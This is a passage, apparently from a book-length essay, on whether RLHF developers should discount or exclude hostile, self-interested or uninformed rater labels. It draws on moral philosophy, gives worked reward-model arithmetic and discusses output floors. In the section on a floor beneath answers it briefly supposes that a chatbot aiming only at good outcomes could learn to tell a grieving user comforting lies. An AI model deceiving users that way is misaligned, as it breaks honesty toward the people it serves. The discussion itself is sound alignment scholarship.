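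The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader filter than Harsanyi's. He held that the only defensible form of utilitarianism counts personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and ignores external preferences, which concern what other people should get. Chang gives Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant might favor the policy because it improves their own chances, which is a personal preference, or out of contempt for black people, which is an external one.

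Dworkin called counting external preferences a form of double counting. Utilitarianism appeals to people partly because it gives everyone's wishes equal weight. But if external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what they want also depends on how much other people like them or approve of how they live. Black law school applicants would then lose out because of bigots with no interest in attending, as well as because of their competitors.

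In a 1979 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart disputes Dworkin's claim that counting other-directed preferences is double counting. In Dworkin's example, swimmers want a swimming pool for themselves, and some non-swimmers want it for the swimmers' sake. Hart replies that counting both groups still counts each person once, and that ignoring the non-swimmers would be "undercounting". Double counting would be giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. He adds that when outsiders are hostile, which is the case that worries Dworkin most, nobody is adding support to anyone else's personal preference, so nothing even looks like double counting.

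Hart thinks that heterosexual liberals, who had nothing to gain, may well have tipped the balance when England reformed its law on homosexuality in 1967. Dworkin's rule would discard their support along with their opponents' hostility. For Hart, any fault in a preference lies in its content, such as a wish to deny others liberty or respect, and not in its being about other people. He also does not think that outvoting people necessarily insults them, since the message may only be "You and your supporters are too few."

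Dworkin later wrote that the phrase was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". His fuller argument imagines a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so a utilitarian must regard the Nazi's theory as false and cannot consistently help it succeed. Chang doubts that this is a contradiction, because a utilitarian can think a view false, argue against it, and still feel bound to count the preferences of those who hold it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) similarly argues that if the Nazi's preference prevailed in the count, it would succeed on utilitarian grounds, which undermines the Nazi's claim to have the true theory of justice. Chang instead objects that counting such preferences turns the utilitarian into a kind of pollster, who would sacrifice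 people's interests to a view because enough others hold it, even while believing it wrong.

Edwin Baker, another legal scholar, suggested excluding only those external preferences that deny people's equal worth. This rule would still count the English liberals' preferences but exclude the Nazi's. Chang points out that it would miss some preferences, since someone can hold that women should not do certain jobs without thinking that women are worth less than men.

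Dworkin's filter also does not exclude the vitamin seller's wish to make money, because that is a personal preference, like the applicant's wish to get into law school. Hart warns that personal preferences can be dangerous too, as when people want to suppress speech that threatens their prosperity. He concludes that some liberties need protection from both personal and external preferences.

### Leaving out kindness as well as malice

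Dworkin's filter removes altruism too. In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends part of this result with a small calculation involving two people. The first cares only about their own welfare. The second also cares about the first person's welfare, but half as much as their own. Each person's "preference score" is how highly they rate an outcome.

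| Outcome | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Total welfare | First person's preference score | Second person's preference score | Total preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Outcome x produces more welfare, but y wins if the preference scores decide, because the scores give the two people's welfare different weights. The first person's welfare counts 1.5 times, fully in their own score and at half weight in the second person's, while the second person's welfare counts only once. Unlike in Dworkin's swimming pool example, something does count more than once here, but it is a person's welfare rather than a vote.

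The same arithmetic applies to malice. If the second person wanted the first to do badly, with a weight of minus one half, the first person's welfare would count only half as much. With two such enemies it would count for nothing, and with three it would count negatively, so society would aim to make the person worse off.

But Ng does not exclude every preference about others. He counts concern for other people when it affects one's own happiness, and leaves out concern that goes beyond this effect. He objects that Dworkin's rule would ignore a mother's grief for her dead child because it concerns someone else. Ng counts the grief as part of her own welfare. To show that the second kind of concern exists, he imagines someone who must press one of two buttons and will then forget everything. One button makes that person slightly happier and sends everyone else to hell, and the other gives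 everyone a good life. He thinks most people would press the second, even though it would leave them slightly less happy.

Ng's approach handles cruelty awkwardly. If a bully actually enjoys someone's humiliation, the enjoyment is part of the bully's welfare, and by Ng's reasoning it should count. Harsanyi would exclude it. Ng does allow officials to ignore many such feelings for practical reasons.

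### Moral views about one's own life, and the Pareto principle

Chang accepts that external preferences should not count but thinks Dworkin excludes too much. Dworkin would also ignore a personal preference that depends on an external one, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang points out that a planner who followed this rule would see the ascetic's simple life as a distortion and have a reason to make the ascetic consume more. The same would apply to environmentalists who enjoy recycling. Chang would instead count moral views when they shape what people want for themselves and ignore them when they concern how others should live. For example, someone's wish not to come across pornography would count, but their wish to stop others from looking at it in private would not.

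A developer could apply this to personal settings. A user who objects to swearing on religious grounds can reasonably ask for a chatbot that does not swear at them, without anyone having to evaluate their religion first.

Chang also faces a conflict that Amartya Sen discovered. Sen imagines a prude and a lewd person with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude doesn't want to read it and the lewd person does, so if only personal preferences count, the lewd person should get the book. But the prude would rather read it than let the lewd person enjoy it, and the lewd person would enjoy the prude's shock even more than the book. Both therefore prefer that the prude read it rather than the lewd person. Ignoring their external preferences leads to an outcome that both like less, which violates the Pareto principle that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

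Sen concluded that the Pareto principle should sometimes give way. Chang instead follows the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who would let people trade away their rights. If both readers agree that the prude should read the book, nobody needs protection from the deal. So the filter applies only when people's preferences conflict.

A user may ask for jokes at their own expense, and a developer who dropped every label favoring a mocking answer would be protecting someone who doesn't want protection. But agreement among raters is not enough reason to keep those labels, because the people being mocked may not be among the raters.

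### Why a discount is not enough

A developer might prefer to give hostile labels less weight rather than none. Chang argues that, for welfare, this only postpones the problem. The utilitarian R.M. Hare had replied to examples like Williams's that no actual Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering involved. Chang answers that the desire does not have to be extraordinarily intense, because a critic can increase the number of Nazis in the example.

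Suppose a harm costs its victim 50 units of welfare and gives each hostile onlooker 1 unit. Fifty onlookers balance the loss, and 51 outweigh it. If a planner discounts their enjoyment by 90%, each onlooker contributes 0.1, and it takes 501. A 99% discount raises the number to 5,001. In general, if each unit of enjoyment has weight w, the harm goes ahead when

n × w > 50

where n is the number of onlookers. For any w above zero, some n is large enough. Only a weight of exactly zero removes the threshold. A planner who knew that there would never be more than 300 onlookers could manage with the 90% discount, but the victim's safety would then depend on the size of the crowd.

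Down-weighting labels has a threshold too, but it depends on proportions. Suppose that every hostile rater picks the mocking answer and everyone else picks the plain one. The fitted reward difference in favor of mockery is then

d = ln(w × hostile labels / other labels)

A 90% discount lowers d by ln(10), or about 2.30. With 70 hostile raters in 100, d falls from 0.85 to −1.46, and the plain answer wins comfortably. With 95 hostile raters, d is still positive, at about 0.64. If the two answers start equally likely and the penalty strength λ is 0.1, the odds for the mocking answer are about 600 to 1. The mocking answer wins whenever hostile raters outnumber the others by more than ten to one.

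A pool that hostile is unlikely for most subjects, so a heavy discount may often be good enough. It is least reliable for a group that nearly everyone in the pool dislikes, which is the group that most needs protecting. Excluding the hostile labels removes the threshold, but it would leave only five labels in the second example and none if every rater were hostile. The reward model would then have to rely on what it learned from other comparisons.

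### Where a label differs from a gain in welfare

The welfare calculation counts the victim's loss as 50, but labels don't record how strongly a rater feels. A rater who would be deeply hurt by an answer gets one label, the same as a rater who finds it mildly amusing. Without any discount, two hostile raters are therefore enough to outvote one target, compared with 51 in the welfare calculation. With the 90% discount, it takes 11. A target who is not a rater has no label at all. The harm depends on how many people later read the chatbot's answers, not on how many raters were hostile.

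A label is also not evidence that anyone gained anything. The hostile rater may never see the finished chatbot. This weakens the parts of the argument about whose happiness to add up, including Ng's, but not the parts about which motives should count.

The distinction between personal and external preferences also works badly for labels, because a rater's choice mostly affects what strangers will read. If developers excluded every judgment about what other people should get, they would remove the hostile labels but also the labels of careful raters who pick the accurate vitamin answer because it is better for the user. Developers would do better to follow Hart and look at what a preference is for, or to follow Harsanyi and look for ill will.

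Even then, removing a label takes out more than the ill will. Harsanyi could leave out the hostile part of a person and keep the rest because people have many separate wishes. A label is a single mark that combines all of a rater's reasons. Suppose 100 raters compare a plain answer with a mocking one that also explains the subject more clearly. Forty of them despise the group and pick the mocking answer. The other 60 are informed and impartial, and 24 of them also pick it because of the clearer explanation. (The numbers are invented.)

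With every label counted, the mocking answer gets 64% and d is about +0.58. Without the 40 hostile labels, it gets 24 of 60, or 40%, and d is about −0.41. That matches the idealized judgment only if the 40 would have divided the same way as everyone else without their contempt. They might not have, perhaps because they know the subject better and care more about the explanation. If 30 of them would have picked the mocking answer anyway, its share would be 54%, and d would be +0.16. Dropping their labels would then give the higher reward to the answer that is wrong by the developer's own standard. To avoid this, the developer would have to estimate how each of the 40 would have judged the answers without the contempt.

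## Judging as an impartial observer would

A developer has to correct hostile raters one at a time to estimate how they would have judged without their contempt. Some philosophers instead start from a single ideal observer, who has no contempt and no stake in the outcome, and define the right choice as the one this observer would approve of.

### Hume's shared viewpoint and Smith's spectator

David Hume observed in 1751 that someone who calls a man vicious expects listeners to condemn the man too, and so has to speak from a viewpoint they can share. Calling him an enemy only describes a private quarrel, and listeners can agree without disliking him themselves. Hume had explained in an earlier book that people need a shared viewpoint because sympathy weakens with distance, so they would constantly contradict each other if everyone judged only from their own position.

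A shared viewpoint does not guarantee much fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) points out that an elitist who thinks the powerful deserve special rights might expect everyone who judges correctly to agree with that view.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith wrote that when two people's interests conflict, we must see those interests through the eyes of a third person who has no particular connection with either. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* traces how Smith thought people learn to do this. They judge others and notice others judging them, and in time they realize that some onlookers are misinformed or have a stake in the matter. Because they want to deserve praise and not just receive it, they start to imagine an onlooker who is informed and has no stake.

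However, *Natural and Artificial Impartiality* (Frazer, 2016) argues that most of Smith's impartial spectators are real people. Anyone who watches a dispute between strangers, with nothing to gain and no favorite, is one. People need to imagine a spectator mainly when they judge themselves, their friends or their family. A rater with no connection to the vitamin trade may therefore be impartial about vitamins without trying, while the seller would have to imagine how an impartial spectator would judge them.

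### Firth's ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth used the idea to define a right act as one that any ideal observer would approve of. He gave the observer six traits, most of which remove a common cause of bad judgment.

Firth's observer knows every nonmoral fact, which rules out mistakes like the belief that the vitamin trials succeeded. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, explains that Firth didn't limit this knowledge to relevant facts because he saw no way to define "relevant" without referring back to the observer. Richard Brandt suggested counting only the facts that would change the observer's reaction. Firth replied that a fact can seem irrelevant because another one is missing. For example, an observer who doesn't know that a man is engaged won't react when he breaks his promise by marrying someone else.

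Campbell repairs Brandt's test by trying each fact alongside every possible combination of the others and counting it as relevant if it ever makes a difference. For example, learning that the vitamin trials used half the usual dose may change a rater's verdict only if the rater also knows that the trials found no benefit. With ten candidate facts, a developer would have to test each one against 512 combinations of the other nine, with new raters each time because people can't unlearn a fact. Campbell offers the test as a definition, not as a practical procedure.

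The observer also imagines all these facts vividly. Firth thought people treat strangers worse than brothers partly because they cannot picture a stranger's joys and sorrows as clearly.

The observer is disinterested, with no private stake such as the seller's profit. The observer is also dispassionate, feeling no anger or contempt that could distort a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Firth as requiring someone "incapable of experiencing any emotions at all". Finally, the observer is consistent and judges similar cases alike, unlike a rater who enjoys a joke about one group but objects to the same joke about their own.

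Finally, the observer is otherwise a normal human being. This guards against a judge so alien that its reactions would have nothing to do with human morality. Even so, Firth accepted that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God".

The theory fits how people treat their own opinions. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) quotes Brandt's observation that we value advice from knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people, and give up moral opinions we trace to self-interest or ignorance. A rater who realized that owning vitamin shares had influenced their label would probably stop defending that label as a judgment, even if they still wanted the shares to rise.

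### The seller's advisor and the observer

Railton's ideal advisor keeps the values of one particular person. If the vitamin seller cares mainly about money, the seller's advisor may still recommend answer B, the false assurance. An impartial observer has no financial interest in the sale, and so lacks the seller's reason to prefer B.

Each rater also has their own advisor, and advisors can disagree, whereas all raters share the same observer. This causes a technical problem for a reward model. If the observer's verdict replaced all 100 vitamin labels, every label would favor the accurate answer, A. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of one only when the reward difference is infinite, so training would keep pushing the two rewards apart until something else stopped it.

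A developer who was 90% sure that the observer would choose A could train on a 10% share for B instead:

d = ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ −2.20

But that number would measure the developer's confidence, whereas the −1.39 fitted to the idealized judgment measures disagreement among the raters, on the assumption that 20 of the 100 would still choose B. Raters can still disagree because the idealized judgment is each rater's own, though made with the observer's impartiality.

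### Impartial in what respect, and toward whom

The philosopher Bernard Gert argued that when we call someone impartial, we must also say in what respect and toward whom. On his definition, a person is impartial in respect R with regard to group G if and only if their actions in respect R are not influenced by which members of G benefit or suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among her children in the care she gives them while preferring them to other people's children. She can also be impartial among the job candidates, but she judges them by merit, which should not affect how she cares for her children.

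A rating task has the same two blanks. Suppose a tenant who stained the carpet asks a chatbot to write a letter requesting the deposit back. Answer C makes the strongest honest case and leaves it to the landlord to bring up the stain. Answer D mentions the stain and offers to pay for cleaning.

One rater is impartial toward all the chatbot's users about how hard it should work for them. This rater would want the same effort for a landlord who asked for help, and picks C. Another rater is impartial toward everyone the letter affects about whose money it should protect. This rater gives the landlord's money the same weight as the tenant's, and picks D, which leaves both with roughly what they are owed. Neither rater has a stake or a false belief, and both fit Gert's definition, so a developer who only tells raters to be impartial could get either label.

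The idealized judgment is impartial between those affected, which specifies the group but not the respect in which they are treated impartially. Even the group can be too narrow if people overlook someone. Ben-Moshe notes that a slaveholder might weigh the interests of other slaveholders fairly and never consider the slaves. He therefore distinguishes a spectator who applies a society's standards fairly from a universal one who counts everybody. He thinks people can move toward the universal view by learning about those they had excluded and imagining life from their position. His example is John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Newton had lived among Africans and used what he had seen to contradict people who said Africans lacked finer feelings. Ben-Moshe grants that Newton's religious conversion may explain part of the change.

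Raters from one country could make the slaveholders' mistake on a smaller scale if they were fair to one another but shared a prejudice against foreigners. Amartya Sen calls impartiality within a fixed group "closed" and recommends seeking the views of people outside the group.

Gert's definition also only rules out an influence on the judge. A rater who tosses a coin for every comparison is perfectly impartial by this definition but produces useless labels, so something other than impartiality must make the judge prefer the better answer.

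### Whether a judge without feelings would care

Firth's observer may not prefer the better answer either. The observer has nothing to sell and so has no selfish reason to choose B, but that does not give it a reason to choose A. By 1979 Brandt doubted that a purely disinterested being would support any moral system. Such a being might vividly imagine the hurt that a mocking answer causes and still be indifferent to it.

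Firth could reply that the observer is otherwise normal, and normal people usually prefer others to be happy. Campbell cites Richard Henson's 1956 objection that nothing on Firth's list ensures this preference. He adds that if an accident killed everyone except sadists and psychopaths, they would be the normal ones.

Firth considered giving the observer love and compassion but decided against it because he thought these virtues help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. That is plausible for a judge who already wants to decide well, since a compassionate person notices more and is less absorbed in their own interests. But it does not explain why a judge without feelings would want to decide well. Smith's spectator avoids this problem by sympathizing with everyone involved. To be impartial, the observer has to give up favoritism and contempt but can still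 care about people.

Margaret Urban Walker worries instead that detached judges miss things. She points out that close friends, loving parents and experienced counselors often learn through their involvement what a situation is like for someone. Similarly, a rater who has nursed a dying relative may see that an accurate answer about a prognosis is needlessly brutal, while a calmer rater sees only that it is accurate. Kawall replies that people can use whatever methods Walker recommends to work out what the observer would approve of. He also suggests making the observer virtuous, so that compassion draws the observer's attention to such details.

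### Building wisdom or kindness into the definition

C.D. Broad pointed out that adding virtues to the ideal observer risks circularity. If an ideal observer is someone who always judges correctly, and a correct judgment is one an ideal observer would make, neither definition explains the other. Telling raters to choose as a wise person would has the same problem, because raters who are not wise do not know what a wise person would choose.

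In *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, Kawall defines a right action as one that an unimpaired, fully informed, virtuous observer would deem right. He accepts that this needs an independent account of virtue, since defining virtue as a tendency to do what is right would be circular. Campbell describes his observer more specifically as benevolent, which means caring impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. This definition contains no moral terms, so it is not circular in Broad's sense.

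In 1971, Jonathan Harrison raised a subtler objection. He argued that if we choose the observer's traits because we already approve of them, we are rigging the result, and will keep redefining the observer until it agrees with us. Campbell admits that he relies on existing moral beliefs to choose the traits, but argues that any moral theory has to start somewhere and that he is proposing an improved concept rather than analyzing the one people have. Ben-Moshe also accepts some circularity. He assumes only that people already connect morality with impartiality, which he thinks even a slaveholder does when judging disputes between slaveholders.

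These replies show that a developer can describe a benevolent observer without circular reasoning, but they don't make the description neutral. Suppose a grieving user asks whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved their mother, and it would have. An observer who cares only about welfare might prefer a comforting falsehood if nobody would ever find out. Someone who values honesty for its own sake would reject that verdict and say the developer had given the observer the wrong values. A developer who uses Campbell's observer has to take a side in that dispute and should tell the raters which one.

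### Parents, friends and impartial rules

Most people think some partiality is admirable. A parent who regarded their child as just one among millions would seem monstrous. In 1793, William Godwin accepted the harsh consequence of strict impartiality. If a fire left time to save only one person, he would rescue Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands, instead of a chambermaid, even if she were his own mother.

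Brad Hooker avoids this by separating three places where impartiality can apply. People can apply rules impartially, let impartial benevolence guide each decision, or use an impartial standard to choose the rules. Hooker prefers the third, and expects some of the rules chosen this way to leave parents plenty of room to favor their children. Cynthia Stark similarly argues that an impartial observer could approve of someone who favors their loved ones. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia calls partialists, object that this gives the wrong reason for favoring loved ones. They think a parent's special concern is good in itself, whether or not it can be justified by an impartial standard.

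For a chatbot, the rule that Hooker's standard selects often matters more than the reason for selecting it. Suppose a father wants help preparing his daughter for a scholarship interview. A rater who judged each answer by its effect on all the applicants might prefer vague advice, because helping the daughter hurts the others' chances. A rater who followed the rule "help each applicant equally well" would prefer a thorough answer. An impartial judge could support that rule as long as the other applicants can get similar help. Likewise, the argument for C in the case of the tenant's letter is weaker if the landlord has no access to a chatbot.

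Raters should still set aside their own partiality. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that common-sense morality expects impartiality mostly in particular roles, such as judge or umpire. A rater comparing answers for strangers is in a similar position. The father may favor his daughter, but a rater whose own child is competing for the same scholarship should not let that decide the label.

### Predicting a judge that nobody can be

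Linda Zagzebski doubts that we can tell what an ideal observer would approve of. She argues that people can try to be impartial, but that it is much harder to imagine knowing everything. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, explaining why Hume did not rely on an ideal observer, adds that people who disagree about an action's effects will disagree in the same way about the observer's view of them. Two raters who read the vitamin trials differently could each be sure that the observer would agree with them.

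Kawall answers that we only need to predict the observer's reactions, not share the observer's viewpoint. A biologist can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. Kawall also separates what makes an action right from how people should decide what to do. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child does not stop to consult an imaginary observer, but the observer can still approve.

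Kawall would predict the observer's reactions by looking to people who are well informed and good. His example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. She treated suffering and injustice as important and ignored irrelevant facts, such as the motion of distant comets. More knowledge seems unlikely to have changed her mind about which facts matter. Kawall concedes that people will sometimes miss hidden motives or unforeseeable consequences, but he thinks we can be reliable in everyday cases without being certain, or even knowing that we know.

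That is a good defense of moral knowledge, and it probably works for the vitamin question, since few people would expect an informed judge with no stake to favor a false health claim. It is less useful to a developer, who needs some evidence that the predictions are reliable before deciding whether to train on them. Marilyn Friedman objects that even someone who reached an impartial standpoint would have no independent way to confirm that they had. Kawall recommends the checks that Friedman herself proposes, such as talking with people who can see one's biases. These can expose particular errors, but they don't give an error rate. Choosing someone like Day as a model also requires judging who is good, and raters who disagree about the answers may disagree about that too.

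### What an instruction to raters can express

Instructions to raters can cover part of Firth's demand for knowledge. A developer can tell raters to read a summary of the vitamin trials before they choose, but can't instruct them to know everything. The developer can also ask them to picture the person who will act on the answer, or the people the answer mocks, though how vividly they do so depends on the rater.

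Consistency is the easiest trait to describe. Raters can ask themselves whether they would pick the same answer if a joke were about their own group, and the developer can check by showing them both versions of the joke.

Telling raters to ignore what they stand to gain does not make them disinterested. Frazer calls the result artificial impartiality, because the rater has a reason to favor one side and must imagine not having it. He calls impartiality natural when the person has no such reason. Experimenters have tried to produce the artificial kind by placing people behind a veil of ignorance, where they choose without knowing which position they will occupy. For the vitamin question, a developer could get closer to the natural kind by hiring raters who do not sell vitamins. Hiding brand names would also help, as journals hide authors' names from reviewers.

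Frazer points out that someone with no stake in a dispute may still dislike one side. A rater can despise a group they have no connection to, and the developer cannot hide the group's name when the answers are about that group. The developer can tell raters to set their contempt aside, but this cannot make them dispassionate, and raters who see their contempt as good sense will not think the instruction applies to them.

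Instructions also cannot make a rater "otherwise normal." That depends on whom the developer hires. If contempt for a group is common where the developer recruits, normal raters will share it.

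## Keeping labels as given and restricting the model's behavior instead

Every correction described so far requires someone to decide that a rater was wrong. Critics of laundering would rather count each label as the rater gave it and prevent bad answers with a form of output filter that limits what the chatbot may say. They argue that people usually know their own interests best, and that correcting labels gives too much power to whoever corrects them and can hide real disagreement.

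### Whether people are the best judges of their own interests

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that there is generally "no one so fit to conduct any business" as the people with a personal interest in it. A critic can combine this claim about who knows best with Harsanyi's preference autonomy. If the informed wants of Ron, the pneumonia patient, determine what is good for him, and Ron usually knows those wants better than a stranger does, then strangers should rarely overrule him.

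Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, accepts a weak version of this principle and rejects several strong ones. The strongest holds that people's interests are whatever they say they are, because nobody else can see into their minds. Goodin replies that people state their interests to get others to act on them, so they have to give reasons that others can follow. Anyone who can follow the reasons can also assess them. Someone who knew how much hiking mattered to the philosopher Jack Smart could work out that easy access to open country was in Smart's interest before he said so.

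Another strong version lets people decide for themselves because they alone will suffer if they decide badly. Goodin concludes that this argument works only when nobody else gets hurt, a situation too rare to guide much policy. A driver who misjudges the distance when passing a tractor, for example, can also injure the people in the oncoming car.

Some defenders say instead that people should take responsibility for their own mistakes. Goodin cites psychological research in which people chose a worse outcome if they could plausibly deny responsibility for it. Holding people responsible can therefore distort the judgments it is meant to respect.

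The remaining claim, that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, is empirical. Goodin accepts it but describes cases where it tends to fail. People who can't bring themselves to pursue a goal may decide that it was never in their interest. People also underrate risks because they think "it will never happen to me", and they find it hard to identify with the pensioners they will become. He thinks public officials can judge better in such cases because they have no personal stake, plan from statistics, and answer to voters.

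A developer fits only part of that description. Developers have statistics about many users, but they also earn money when users come back, and users cannot vote them out. If a user rates advice about their own career, Goodin's argument does little to justify the developer overruling that rating.

However, the best-judge principle doesn't justify keeping most labels as given, because a hired rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question is not judging their own interests. Even if the vitamin seller knows their own interests, that is no reason to trust their judgment of what is good for customers.

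### The power of whoever makes the corrections

The objection about power applies to hired raters too. Suppose a developer asks 100 raters to compare an answer that recommends the developer's paid plan with one that says the free plan is enough for most people. Sixty choose the second answer. The developer sincerely believes that half of those 60 don't understand the paid plan, and drops their labels. The fitted reward difference in favor of the free-plan answer changes from

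d = ln(60 / 40) ≈ 0.41

to

d = ln(30 / 40) ≈ −0.29

The chatbot now learns to recommend the paid plan, even though nobody lied. The 30 raters will probably never find out that their labels had no effect.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that every method of cleaning preferences borrows standards from outside the preferences. Someone has to decide which facts an informed rater needs, and economists who ignore choices made under "ancillary conditions", such as addiction, have to decide which conditions those are. The preferences don't determine the answers, so the person doing the cleaning has to choose them.

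Automation could make this power harder to challenge. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They warn that people may lose ways to contest the values built into models as researchers replace human raters with synthetic data and AI judges, though a review of papers can't measure this effect. The concern also applies to corrected labels, because a developer who replaces a rater's verdict with an estimate removes the rater's only contribution. Keeping the original labels and publishing the rules for correcting them would at least let outsiders check the corrections.

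The developer influences raw labels too. Edelman and colleagues point out that because the possible comparisons are endless, anyone who wants to learn a person's values must choose which few to ask about. For example, a developer might test whether someone values integrity by asking about cases where telling the truth would be unkind. Kazeev and Phan (2026) write in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that aligning a model with aggregate preferences means, in practice, aligning it with whichever preferences the developer had the budget to sample.

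Still, raters can surprise a developer who only chooses the question, as the 60 who favored the free plan did. If the developer also corrects the labels, they can change the answers they didn't expect.

### Disagreement as information

Standard RLHF treats disagreement between raters mostly as noise. Critics reply that the disagreement may reflect a divided public, or show that some raters understand something the others miss. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) cites research on posts by drag queens, which often get high toxicity scores because the writers use insults playfully.

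Suppose 10 of 100 raters know this community, and 9 of them see that a post is harmless. Of the other 90 raters, 81 find it offensive and 9 do not, so 18% of all raters call the post harmless. A developer who removes raters for often disagreeing with the majority, as a quality check, might well remove the 10 who know the community, and the share would fall to 10%.

The idealized judgment is meant to avoid this mistake by informing the 90 instead of removing the 10. If most of the 90 changed their minds once they understood the joke, the correction would turn the minority view into the majority view. Correction can therefore support a minority view or erase it, depending on whether the developer recognizes which side is missing something.

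Some disagreements would remain even if everyone understood everything. Leibo and colleagues argue that people in the same society can differ fundamentally about values, and that they live together through courts, legislatures and shared norms. They therefore reject the search for a hidden goal that everyone shares. This includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. They say that trying to align everyone may end with one group imposing its values on the rest.

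But leaving the labels alone does not keep the disagreement alive in the chatbot. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 over whether answers about terminal illness should be blunt or gentle, and the two answers start out equally likely. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1, the odds in favor of the blunt answer become

(60 / 40)^(1/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1

The dataset still records what the 40 thought, but a chatbot trained to the optimum would give the gentle answer less than 2% of the time.

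Preserving the minority view takes a different design. Leibo and colleagues describe models that present a range of acceptable views, models that users can steer toward their own perspective, and models that give each answer as often as the population does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests changing whose labels count. If most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a developer could choose raters from the people it affects most, who also tend to know more about its effects. The paper also considers a veto, such as giving copyright owners the right to refuse a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, even though most users might say they would enjoy it.

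Using a veto or specially chosen raters means not counting every label as given. So the argument from disagreement is a good reason to keep the original records and to be careful about removing outliers, but a weak reason to fit one reward model to the raw labels.

### A floor beneath the model's answers

Instead of cleaning the labels, a developer can set limits that no number of labels can override. Kazeev and Phan propose a floor made up of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They borrow its structure from constrained optimization:

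maximize competence, subject to accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

The model may not give a false answer, however competent the answer is in other respects. It can always refuse, which satisfies all the constraints but doesn't help the user, so refusal is a fallback for when no acceptable answer exists.

Under this rule the developer would exclude answer B, the false assurance about the vitamin, even if all 100 raters chose it. The rule would also forbid a comforting lie to the grieving user who asks whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved their mother. A system that aimed only at good outcomes could learn to tell such lies, so Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint. They still let the model choose what to emphasize and how gradually to give the information, as an honest doctor would.

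They defend these four standards by saying that developers can check each one against something other than approval. Developers can test accuracy with forecasting scores, competence with results, honesty by comparing what the model asserts with its own internal probabilities, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably and impartially. Developers would train the model to meet this floor first, then use preferences to adapt it to local language, customs and real tradeoffs, such as how much weight career advice should give to family.

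Kazeev and Phan support their case with surveys in which popular attitudes conflict with the floor. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable, which is fairly direct evidence that many people tolerate bribery. They also report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. This is weaker evidence, because someone can think bribery works and still hate it. Neither survey measured which chatbot answer people would prefer.

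Someone also has to decide what the floor requires. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defense of it comes from a particular tradition, but argue that an external check makes a standard less arbitrary than a vote. That is persuasive about the vitamin, where the trials settle the matter. It is less persuasive about lawfulness, because they don't want models to obey every statute, and forecasting scores can't determine which laws deserve obedience. If a law requires a model to leave something out, they would have it comply as narrowly as possible and tell the user. If a law requires the model to assert something false, the developer must either violate the floor or leave the country.

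They also compromise on strictness. A chatbot that lectured everyone who wanted a sales pitch would lose its users, so they would let it write a persuasive pitch but not invent a testimonial. More generally, they would hold the model to a higher standard of integrity than the surrounding society's, and raise that standard as institutions allow. Someone must again judge how much higher it should be.

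Someone who writes a floor nonetheless has less room for hidden favoritism than someone who corrects labels one at a time. A published rule against false health claims applies to every vitamin company, and outsiders can test whether the chatbot follows it. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version of the floor with its reasons and inviting affected communities, researchers and regulators to challenge it.

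### Fitting the standard to the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* starts from the assistant's job rather than from a rule about accuracy. When raters score how well an answer follows instructions, they are judging whether it is good of its kind, not what they want or what would be best overall. The paper therefore treats labels as evidence about a standard. For a general-purpose assistant, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and refuses to harm other people.

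A developer who treats labels as evidence can learn from the seller's label without accepting it as correct. The label may be evidence that answer B is clearer, even though B is false. But the developer has to know something about the seller's motives to tell what the label is evidence of, so the problem of correction remains, though it is less severe.

The need to predict idealized judgment returns when the people affected negotiate the standard. They cannot meet about every case, so the paper suggests that developers could use the norms that people would hypothetically agree on. A developer then predicts an idealized agreement about rules instead of an idealized verdict about answers. This requires far fewer predictions, and people can debate a handful of rules more easily than millions of labels. Kazeev and Phan worry that negotiators who accept corruption or discrimination might write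 it into the standard, so they would make the floor non-negotiable.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that one standard could suit every job. Their central idea is appropriateness, the shared sense of how to behave in a particular setting, which people enforce through approval and disapproval. For example, swearing can be appropriate for a comedy-writing assistant but not for a kindergarten teacher's assistant. Leibo and colleagues propose that the company behind a base model provide the fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and that communities and app developers adapt copies of the model to their own norms.

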